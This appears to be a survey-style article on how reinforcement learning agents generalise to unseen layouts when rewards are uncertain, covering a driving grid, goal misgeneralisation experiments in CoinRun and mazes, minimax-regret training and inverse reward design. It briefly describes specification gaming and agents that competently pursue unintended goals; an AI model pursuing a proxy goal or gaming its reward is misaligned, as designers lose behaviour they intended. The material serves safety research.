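# Out-of-distribution generalisation of reinforcement learning agents under reward uncertainty

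## Training layouts, new layouts and uncertain rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Training usually takes place in simulation and covers a limited number of layouts. A layout, or level, is one arrangement of walls, obstacles, goals and terrain. After training, the agent has to act in layouts it has never met. Some of these contain situations for which it never received a reward, and the rewards it did receive are consistent with several different values for those situations. Researchers who work on out-of-distribution generalisation under reward uncertainty study how agents behave in such situations and how to make them behave better.

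### A car that has never met an obstacle on the road

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) uses a small driving task that poses the whole problem. The world is a grid with a two-lane road in the middle and a shoulder on either side. The car stays at the bottom of the picture while the world scrolls down towards it. It moves at 0 to 3 cells per step but sees only two cells ahead, so at full speed it travels one cell further than it can see. Obstacles appear at random in each new stretch, at most one on each half of the picture. During training they appear only on the shoulders. After training, the car moves to a version where obstacles can also appear on the road. It receives no rewards there and learns nothing further.

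The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. A *state* includes everything that matters about the present moment, which here means the car's position and speed and the positions of the visible obstacles. An *action* is one of the agent's options, which for the car are accelerate, brake, cruise, change lane left and change lane right. The *transition* probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history makes no difference to those chances. In the car task, the effects of actions are deterministic. For example, braking lowers the speed by one unit from the following step on, and a lane change reduces forward progress by one cell. New obstacles, however, appear at random.

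The *reward* function attaches a number to each combination of state, action and next state. The car earns +1 for every cell it moves forward, −2 for every cell it crosses off the road, and −2 times its speed when it hits an obstacle. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state a probability for each action. Policies compete on their *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

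G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the weight given to future rewards decreases over time. If γ is 0.9, a car that cruises forever at speed 3 on a clear road has a return of 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

### Three kinds of new layout

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) handles collections of layouts by adding a context to the Markov decision process. The context is a random seed or a list of settings that determines the layout and stays fixed throughout an episode. Training draws contexts from some distribution, and how hard the agent's task is depends on how that distribution relates to the later layouts.

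In the mildest case, the later layouts are unseen but come from the same distribution. Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI, is an example. The usual protocol trains an agent on 200 randomly generated levels and tests it on the generator's full range. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) use the same arrangement in a small grid with one goal and one lava cell. Their test layouts share the rewards and transitions of the training layouts and differ only in the starting state. For the car, this would be a new sequence of obstacles along the shoulders. The agent may still fail, even though training contained every kind of danger it will meet.

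The training process gave an obstacle on the road a probability of exactly zero. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses *out-of-distribution* for a mismatch between the conditions represented in training and those the agent meets on deployment. The mismatch can look slight. Here, the car has encountered both obstacles and the road in training, and only the combination is new. Kirk and colleagues call a test on new combinations of familiar values combinatorial interpolation, and they distinguish it from extrapolation, where values lie beyond the combinations that training spans.

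Other layouts contain a new kind of object. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) includes such cases in its classification of novelties, some of which produce states and observations that never occurred before. It also classifies novelties by their effect on the best solution. A barrier makes the solution longer, a shortcut makes it shorter (a door that used to need a key now needs none), and a third type leaves its length unchanged (the door now needs a different key). Suppose a striped panel appears on the car's road. It could be a barricade, a ramp or a patch of paint, and the training rewards give no basis for guessing which, because they don't cover such a panel even on the shoulder.

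A change of layout can affect different parts of the problem, which Kirk and colleagues illustrate with self-driving cars. Driving in another city changes the starting states, meaning where things are. Weather and lighting change how a state looks, a different road surface changes the transitions, and a different destination changes the reward. Wibowo and colleagues add changes to how the policy itself is implemented, such as running it at lower numerical precision. These categories overlap in practice. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing robustness, treats changes of camera, lighting or colour as acting mainly on what the agent observes, but notes that moving a goal or an object may also alter transitions and rewards. In the car example, obstacles scroll into view as the car drives, so letting them appear on the road changes the probabilities of the next state, even though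 a person would see only a change in positions.

### Why the training rewards leave the collision open

The reward function need not have changed at all for the agent to be in difficulty. It may simply never have seen the relevant part. Consider two reward functions. Under function A, hitting any obstacle costs twice the speed. Under function B, hitting an obstacle on the shoulder costs twice the speed and hitting one on the road costs nothing. Both include the +1 for each cell forward and the −2 for each cell off the road. For a single step at speed 3 they give these rewards:

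| What the car drives over | Occurs in training? | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three clear road cells | Yes | +3 | +3 |
| Three clear shoulder cells | Yes | −3 | −3 |
| Three shoulder cells, one with an obstacle | Yes | −9 | −9 |
| Three road cells, one with an obstacle | No | −3 | +3 |

People find B contrived because they know what a collision is. The agent learns only from images and rewards, and every penalised collision it has experienced also took place off the road.

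A and B are two of infinitely many candidates. Let an on-road collision earn x times the speed, for any number x. Setting x to −2 gives A, setting it to 0 gives B, and every other value fits the training rewards just as well. Each value gives a *reward hypothesis*, a reward function consistent with what the agent has experienced. The best action depends on which hypothesis is right. Suppose the car is travelling at speed 3 with an obstacle in its path and a clear lane beside it. Driving on earns 3 + 3x in that step, while changing lanes earns 2. Driving on therefore earns more whenever x is above −1/3, but the training rewards don't determine whether it is.

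In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) study agents that can observe their rewards only some of the time. They call a problem unsolvable when no single policy is best under all the reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart, and hopeless when any policy at all might be the best one. The car's problem is unsolvable but not hopeless. Driving along the shoulder loses a point per cell under every value of x, so it is always worse than standing still, and the agent can rule it out with only partial knowledge of the reward.

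### Ignorance and chance

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) explains the usual distinction between two kinds of uncertainty with a coin and a word. Nobody can say how a fair coin will land, and studying the coin further will not help, because the uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from chance. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle it. This uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge. The car faces aleatoric uncertainty about which side the next obstacle will appear on, and epistemic uncertainty about the penalty for hitting one on the road. An agent that guards only against chance is not protected from its ignorance of the penalty, since the reward for a given collision does not depend on chance.

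Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from, so textbooks are wrong to define it, as they often do, as the part that more data would remove. In the car example, a million more hours among shoulder obstacles would not reduce the uncertainty about x, but one collision on the road would reveal it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the general point with a construction of two places. All training examples come from the first place, where the labels are coin flips. At the second place, the label equals a hidden bit. Data from the first place carry no information about that bit, so the uncertainty about the second place stays at one full bit however large the dataset grows. A single observation at the second place removes it.

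Young also calculates what happens when a small share of the training examples does come from the second place. With n examples, the uncertainty barely falls until that share reaches roughly one in n. If the training generator put an obstacle on the road once in a million steps, such a layout would count as in-distribution, but a car trained for ten thousand steps would almost certainly have learned no more about it than the car that could never have met one. The distinction between rare and out-of-distribution layouts is therefore much less sharp in practice than in theory. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also argues that researchers have given the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" too many meanings.

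### Uncertain rewards and uncertain dynamics

An agent can also be uncertain about the transitions, meaning what its actions will do, and most work on robust planning concerns this kind of uncertainty. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, considers all transition probabilities that are plausible given the data, scores each policy by its worst return across them, and mostly treats the rewards as known. Less has been written about uncertain rewards with known transitions. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) argues that this case matters in practice because engineers can estimate transition probabilities from data, whereas rewards are harder to specify because people have to set them by hand.

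The two kinds of ignorance also differ mathematically. If the transitions are known, a policy fixes how often the agent will pass through each combination of state, action and next state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of d × r over all combinations, where d is this discounted frequency and r is the reward. A different reward hypothesis changes r but not d. For the car, each policy's return is therefore a straight line in x, which is steeper the more often and the faster the policy drives into obstacles on the road. If the transitions are uncertain, so are the frequencies, and the calculation loses this simple form. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) shows that a robust planning problem that can be intractable in general is solvable in polynomial time when only the rewards are uncertain and the set of possible rewards in each state is itself easy to optimise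 over.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues rely on this and consider only uncertain rewards. They assume that their car's movement and the likelihood of obstacles appearing on the road are known, and that only the reward for hitting an obstacle is unknown. They call this a strong assumption. In their motivating example, a self-driving car encounters snow for the first time. The snow changes how the road looks, but it also makes the road slippery, which violates the assumption by changing the transitions.

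### What counts as caution

In everyday speech, a cautious person asks for guidance, prefers the option with a certain outcome when two look about equally good, or seeks out situations where mistakes do little harm. Mohammedalamen and colleagues turn these habits into a definition an algorithm can use by defining caution as "risk aversion in the face of epistemic uncertainty" that remains after repeated experience of the environment. This excludes aversion to ordinary bad luck, so a car that crawled along a familiar road because obstacles appear at random would be risk-averse but not cautious.

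In the driving task, a cautious policy does tolerably well even if x is strongly negative. This requires planning, because a car at full speed that sees an obstacle two cells ahead cannot brake in time. Braking affects only the following step, so the car must already have slowed down when it approaches a stretch it cannot yet see.

The definition does not guarantee sensible behaviour. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, an earlier version of the same paper, warn that robustness to epistemic uncertainty makes an agent cautious only if its uncertainty takes the right form. If x is close to zero in every hypothesis the agent considers, driving straight through is the best action under even the most pessimistic one.

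An agent can also be too cautious. A stationary car hits nothing and earns zero whatever x is, so no policy has a more certain outcome, but the car makes no progress. Changing into a clear lane at speed 3 avoids the collision just as surely and earns 2 in that step under every hypothesis, so an agent that compares worst cases will prefer it to stopping, whereas an agent that only avoids uncertainty has no reason to. An evaluation could also miss this difference. Mohammedalamen and colleagues define no reward for the new layouts and judge the car by its behaviour, and counting only collisions would rank the stationary car first. Kenton and colleagues guard against this in their lava grid by reporting both the share of layouts solved and the share that end in the lava. They consider it an acceptable failure to wander for fifty steps without reaching the goal, but not to enter the lava. An agent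 that never moved would therefore avoid the unacceptable failure but score zero for layouts solved.

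## What agents do when goals and obstacles move, and how the choice of training layouts changes it

An agent that fails in a new layout may have lost its skills, so that it runs into walls, gets stuck or acts at random. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this a failure of capability generalisation. The agent may instead have kept its skills but be using them to pursue the wrong goal, such as by going to the wrong place, which they call *goal misgeneralisation*.

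*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in two ways. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D landscape in an order that changed each episode, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map. When they left the view alone but replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent crossed the terrain as skilfully as before but followed the bot and collected penalties. It scored worse than an agent that stood still or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

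The reward function in this experiment was correct throughout, so Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from *specification gaming*, where an agent scores highly on a reward function that its designers got wrong. The reward function still did not single out one goal, because following the other player earned about as much in training as visiting the spheres in order. The same gap left the car in the previous section without a value for collisions on the road.

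To decide whether a failing agent is pursuing a goal at all, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path. Either the agent is seeking reward under some reward function, or it is following a fixed rule that serves no goal. Each explanation averages over many candidates, such as one reward function for every square the agent might be trying to reach. In a small grid world, the comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-seeking agent, and about 0.07 for a path that ended in aimless movement. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough for it to perform the task well.

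### Coins, cheese and keys

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen suite. A character starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. Agents did much better when just 2% of their training levels had randomly placed coins.

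An agent can hit a coin by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. Even the agents trained only with coins at the end of the level missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so they were responding to it at least a little. Shah and colleagues found less sign of this when they repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Across ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes each, their agents' average score was almost the same whether or not the coin was visible. Modest variety in training again made a large difference. When coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

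Langosco and colleagues also looked at what their agents had learned instead. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. On 950 game images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode the estimate peaked just to the left of the end wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor carried on to the right all 114 times that it reached the wall. It would have stopped there if it had been seeking the states the critic rated highest. The actor had learned to move right, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have led to the wrong prediction of its behaviour.

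More variety in training was necessary in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless.

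Dangers can move or disappear too. Shah and colleagues built a grid world where monsters chase the agent, each collision costs a point, and each apple earns one. A shield destroys the next monster that attacks. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them during training. In 200-step test episodes, they destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. By destroying the monsters, they had created a situation they had hardly ever met in training, even though the layout had not been changed. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the monster-free stage and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

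*DistShift* is a small grid with lava to avoid, and both the lava and the goal stay fixed during training. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses it for a case study of agents whose policies are decision trees, which a person can read as if-then rules. The learned tree was good enough for the training layout but did not express the general task of reaching the goal and avoiding the lava. Because the agent had only one layout to learn from, this may reflect a lack of skill more than a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues expect goal misgeneralisation only where training is varied enough to teach robust skills, since otherwise agents tend to memorise sequences of moves.

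### Which of the possible goals an agent learns

When several goals fit the training rewards, which one the agent pursues depends on the network and its training history. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences on a larger scale. They trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, then trained most of them again with another object. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. The agents chose consistently, although nothing in training required them to. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess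 rating. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

Shape tended to influence these agents more than colour did, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. Individual features differed a great deal, with crosses having the strongest influence and the colour black the weakest, so a test with a single pair of objects is weak evidence about shape and colour in general. After the second stage of training, the agents still gave some value to features of the first goal, even if the second goal did not share them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second goal's new features. Brown and Young used a single architecture and one training run per agent, so the ranking of features may not hold for other networks.

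### Why the best policy for the training layouts may be the wrong aim

A lack of variety in training could explain these failures, but Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that looking for the best policy in the training layouts is also a problem, even when later layouts come from the same distribution. They imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, it can learn to read every map perfectly, so relying on the map is optimal there. But if it misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, it would do better there by looking through the windows.

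The map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot doesn't know how to read it. Ghosh and colleagues show that this has the same effect as hidden information. They model the problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state. The model uses a belief, which is a probability distribution over all the environments that the agent's training experience leaves possible. Each episode takes place in a single environment drawn at random from this belief. The agent sees its current state but not which environment it is in. The researchers call this the *epistemic POMDP*. If the real environment comes from the distribution that the agent assumed before training, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return after training.

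The best policy in such a model usually needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about which environment the agent is in. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate this with a task in which an agent labels a picture of a piece of clothing. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. When a standard agent's first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until the episode ended. This doesn't lower the agent's score in training, because it learns to label every training picture correctly on the first guess.

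Suppose the agent believes a picture is 80% likely to be a shirt and 20% likely to be a coat. Guessing "shirt" and then "coat" loses 0.2 points on average. An agent without memory cannot do this and has to randomise. Its best policy guesses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of how likely it believes that label is, so it guesses "shirt" two thirds of the time and loses 0.8 points on average. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere does not achieve this, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent is about each picture. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the best policy may take actions that are not optimal in any of the possible environments. Looking through the windows is an example, since in each possible environment a robot that knew how to read the maps would use them instead.

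Computing the best policy exactly is impractical in large environments. The researchers' approximation, called LEEP, trains four policies, each on its own random resample of the training levels. Each policy is penalised for departing from a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. With 200 training levels, LEEP did better in new levels than PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in three Procgen games and about equally well in a fourth. With only 50 levels of the maze game, PPO's score in new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained agent, which moved at random. LEEP did not have this problem. However, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, it is there in every resample too, so resampling creates no disagreement about it among the four policies.

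A car that hedges in this sense can still take risks. After training, nothing the car observes depends on x, the unknown reward per unit of speed for hitting an obstacle on the road, so its expected return depends on x only through the average value of x under its belief. If it gives a probability of 90% to x = 0 and 10% to x = −2, the average is −0.2. At speed 3, driving into the obstacle then has an expected reward of 2.4 in that step, while changing lanes earns 2, so a car that maximises expected return will hit the obstacle.

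### Layouts that tell two goals apart

The standard way to train on many layouts is *domain randomisation*, which draws layouts at random from a fixed generator and maximises the average return. The CoinRun results suggest that a small share of informative layouts can be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how small that share can be and whether another way of choosing layouts makes better use of it.

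They consider two reward functions, a true goal and a *proxy goal*. Training uses only the true goal, but the agent may come to pursue the proxy goal, which nobody wrote down. A layout is *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one, so training there gives the agent no reason to abandon the proxy goal. A layout is *C-distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal.

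A mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. The proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. If the shortest path to the cheese has d steps, the best possible return is γ^(d−1), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and cheese five steps away, this is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. The table compares the best possible return with the return of a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there. *Regret* is the difference between the two. In the second layout, the cheese is not on the way to the corner.

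| Layout | Best possible return | Return of the corner-seeking mouse | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, five steps away | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, five steps away | 0.656 | 0 | 0.656 |
| Cheese behind walls, out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the second layout distinguishes the two goals. If it makes up 1% of training and the first layout makes up the rest, the corner-seeking mouse averages 0.650, against 0.656 for a mouse that always goes to the cheese. Real training stops at a nearly optimal policy. If any policy within 0.01 of the best average is good enough, training may well stop at the corner-seeking mouse, which earns nothing if the cheese is never in the corner after training.

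The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalises this example. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and let the share of C-distinguishing layouts rise from α in training to β afterwards, with all other layouts non-distinguishing. Suppose training may accept any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training could accept a policy that, after training, is optimal for the proxy goal but falls more than βC short of the best return under the true goal. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing layouts and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

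This shows that a bad outcome is possible, but how likely it is depends on which goals the network tends to learn. The theorem also doesn't guarantee safety once α exceeds ε. In the example, the corner-seeking mouse loses 0.656 in each distinguishing layout, so it stays within the tolerance until such layouts make up about 1.5% of training. Longer training may lower ε, but however small it gets, mistakes in a sufficiently rare kind of layout can still go uncorrected.

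### Letting an adversary choose the layouts

The alternative is to minimise the largest expected regret. An adversary, usually part of the training program, chooses the mix of layouts on which the current policy has the highest expected regret, and the agent trains on that mix. For the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary would choose only layouts with the cheese away from the corner, raising the average regret from 0.007 to 0.656. The mouse would then have to learn to go to the cheese to do nearly as well as possible.

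The second theorem states that any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best expected return after training, whatever mix of the layouts it then meets. The agent can see which layout it is in, so a single policy could be optimal in all of them, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε also has an expected regret of at most ε in any mix. Suppose the mouse goes straight to the cheese with probability p in the second layout and otherwise to the corner. Its regret there is 0.656 × (1 − p), which stays below 0.01 only if p is at least 98.5%. Under domain randomisation with a 1% share for the second layout, p could be zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that only policies meeting this regret condition are within ε of the best return in every possible mix.

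The theorem requires an adversary that maximises regret. An adversary that minimises the mouse's return could choose a layout where the cheese is out of reach, and the mouse would learn nothing because every policy earns zero there. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a return-minimising adversary in a similar maze, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of its stored layouts for most training mixes, and the agents did not learn to handle even ordinary layouts. Regret is zero when the cheese is unreachable, so a regret-maximising adversary gains nothing by choosing such layouts.

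The guarantee also weakens if the agent cannot tell which layout it is in. If two layouts look the same but require opposite moves, no policy can have zero regret in both. The worst mix may then have so much unavoidable regret that the agent has no incentive to do well in easier mixes. The theorem still holds here, but with an extra term for the difference in unavoidable regret.

### Regret-based training in three grid worlds

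Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three environments, all mazes of 13 by 13 squares. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first environment and on a dish, the proxy goal, in the second. The third was a version of the keys and chests task, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary layouts and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing layouts in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also trained some agents with no distinguishing layouts and others with only those. They tested all agents on layouts from the distinguishing generator.

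Agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the wrong goal until the share of distinguishing layouts in training reached about 10% in the corner maze and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. They kept their skills: they still did well in ordinary layouts, and in the two cheese mazes they reached the corner or the dish when the cheese was elsewhere. Because the share needed varies between environments, the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. The share also depends on how the agent observes the maze. The main dish experiments gave the agent six identical copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, to make the dish easier to learn. With a single copy of each, even domain randomisation was fairly robust with few distinguishing layouts.

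The researchers used two existing methods for regret-based training. Prioritised level replay keeps a stock of layouts, adds new ones from the training generator and retains those with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to layouts in its stock, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, these changes never moved the cheese or the dish, so ACCEL could make variants of a distinguishing layout it had found but could not turn an ordinary layout into a distinguishing one.

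Both methods need to estimate regret, which requires an estimate of the best possible return. The practical version uses the highest return that any version of the agent has achieved in the layout. An idealised version calculates the best return exactly with a graph algorithm, which is feasible only because the mazes are so simple. With exact regret, ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three environments, even when only one training layout in 100,000 was distinguishing. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of training layouts were distinguishing, while domain randomisation still failed.

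The other combinations were less robust, and each stopped working below some share of distinguishing layouts. Prioritised replay with estimated regret was the weakest overall. Replay can only repeat layouts that the generator has already produced. When the generator produced no distinguishing layouts, regret-based training also failed, unless the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. The researchers also tried the cheese in 122 different places in a maze with fixed walls and a fixed starting position. Several agents that did well overall still went wrong for particular cheese positions.

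In the keys and chests environment, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing layouts, so an agent is unlikely to get a high return there by luck. If the best return so far is no better than the agent's current return, the estimated regret is zero, and the method discards layouts that would correct the agent. ACCEL's ability to explore more layouts made this worse, because errors in the estimates had more influence on which layouts it chose.

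Regret-based runs also took about twice as long, since the agent has to play extra episodes to estimate regret. Training with domain randomisation for longer only partly closed the gap. In the dish maze, when one in 1,000 layouts was distinguishing, the agent gradually learned the intended goal as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. When distinguishing layouts were rarer, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods had done within 200 million.

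### When the reward is wrong in the rare layouts

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train in distinguishing layouts and that the reward function is correct there. If every layout available before deployment is non-distinguishing, an adversary cannot find a distinguishing one, and the agent needs another source of information, such as a mentor it can ask for help. Designers are especially likely to make mistakes in unusual cases they did not think about, and the researchers acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in these cases.

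An adversary that maximises regret can make such a mistake more harmful. Suppose the designer of the car simulator penalises collisions on the shoulder but forgets those on the road, so x is 0 in the code when the designer would want −2. Suppose also that obstacles appear on the road in one layout out of 10,000. Under domain randomisation, the car would rarely meet one, so the mistake would have little influence on what it learned.

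The adversary calculates regret from the reward function in the code. With x at 0, changing lanes at speed 3 earns 1 less than driving straight through the obstacle, so avoiding the obstacle has a regret of 1. The adversary therefore has an incentive to show the car more obstacles until the car stops avoiding them. The second theorem still holds, but its guarantee applies to the wrong reward function, and the car hits obstacles more reliably than if the adversary had never found those layouts.

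Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing layouts. The adversary would still help find these layouts. But the agent would treat the reward in the code as only one piece of evidence about what the designer wanted, and would have to consider other reward functions the designer might have meant.

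## Inferring the intended reward from the reward the designer wrote

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how an agent could treat the reward in its code as evidence about the reward its designer intended. In the paper's example, Alice, an engineer, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt, and the reward function she writes, called the proxy reward, works well on both. When the robot later encounters lava, the proxy gives it an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight in. Alice chose a reward that led to good behaviour in the layouts she had in mind, and she never decided that lava was harmless.

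*Inverse reward design* infers the rewards Alice may have intended from the proxy she wrote and the training layout she wrote it for. If two reward functions would produce the same behaviour in that layout, her choice of proxy is no evidence for one over the other, even if one of them is the proxy itself. The inference depends on what else Alice could have written, and people interpret speech in a similar way. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

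### How the proxy changes the robot's belief

The method describes a route by its *features*, such as the number of dirt, grass and lava cells on it. Each feature has a weight, and the reward for a route is the weighted sum of its features. Let w stand for the true weights and w̃ for the weights in the proxy. A robot that plans with the proxy in the training layout will have certain average feature counts, φ̃. The true return that Alice gets by writing this proxy is then w · φ̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write a proxy the higher this return is:

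P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

The number β describes how good Alice is at designing rewards. If it is 0, she picks a proxy at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks one of the best. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ) over all the proxies she could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule turns this into the *posterior*, the robot's belief about the true weights after seeing the proxy:

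P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the *prior*, the belief that the robot started with.

Suppose the training layout offers two routes to the target: a dirt route over six cells of dirt, and a shortcut over two cells of dirt and two of grass. Alice can write only two proxies, one that sends the robot along the dirt route and one that sends it over the shortcut. The true weight is −1 for dirt, either −1 or −4 for grass, and either 0 or −10 for lava. The robot gives each of these four reward hypotheses a prior probability of 25% and sets β to 0.5. Alice writes the proxy for the dirt route.

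| Weight on grass | Weight on lava | Return on the dirt route | Return on the shortcut | Chance that Alice writes the dirt-route proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −6 | −4 | 27% | 12% |
| −1 | −10 | −6 | −4 | 27% | 12% |
| −4 | 0 | −6 | −10 | 88% | 38% |
| −4 | −10 | −6 | −10 | 88% | 38% |

Alice's choice raises the probability that grass has a weight of −4 from 50% to 77%. The probability that lava is harmful stays at 50%, because neither route contains lava and its weight does not affect the calculation. The inference still matters for lava because it leaves the robot uncertain, whereas a robot that took the proxy literally would treat the proxy's value for lava as settled.

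How the robot treats lava now depends on the prior and on how it plans. Like the car in the previous section, a robot that maximises expected reward may take the risk if it thinks harm is unlikely enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among weights sampled from the posterior.

Finding a prior that is neutral in every environment is also hard. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that a prior constructed for one environment can be biased in another. In its example, the prior gives the reward functions that make one policy optimal in the second environment a different total probability from those that make the alternative optimal.

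### Why the posterior is hard to compute

In the example, Z(w) has only two terms. A real designer could write any weights, so the sum runs over infinitely many proxies, and each term requires solving a planning problem to find out how the robot would behave. The robot cannot ignore Z(w), because Z(w) differs between hypotheses. Statisticians call such a likelihood "doubly intractable".

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first draws a limited number of proxies at random, finds the robot's behaviour under each, and sums over the sample. Including the hypothesis under consideration among the proxies helped.

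The second replaces the sum over proxies with the β-th power of a sum over all the routes the robot could take in the training layout. This turns the problem into *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour. The robot uses the proxy to plan a route in the training layout, then treats that route as if Alice had demonstrated it β times. A higher β means the robot assumes Alice is more skilled at designing rewards. Reducing the proxy to behaviour loses little information, because the method uses a proxy only as evidence of which behaviour is good in the training layout.

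### The Lavaland experiments

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The paper compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used either approximation of inverse reward design, and recorded the share of runs in which each robot entered lava.

In two of the four conditions, the robot had ready-made features for the terrain. The side-effect condition had one indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava, and the researchers drew the proxy reward's weights at random. Since there was no lava in training, its weight carried no information about the intended reward.

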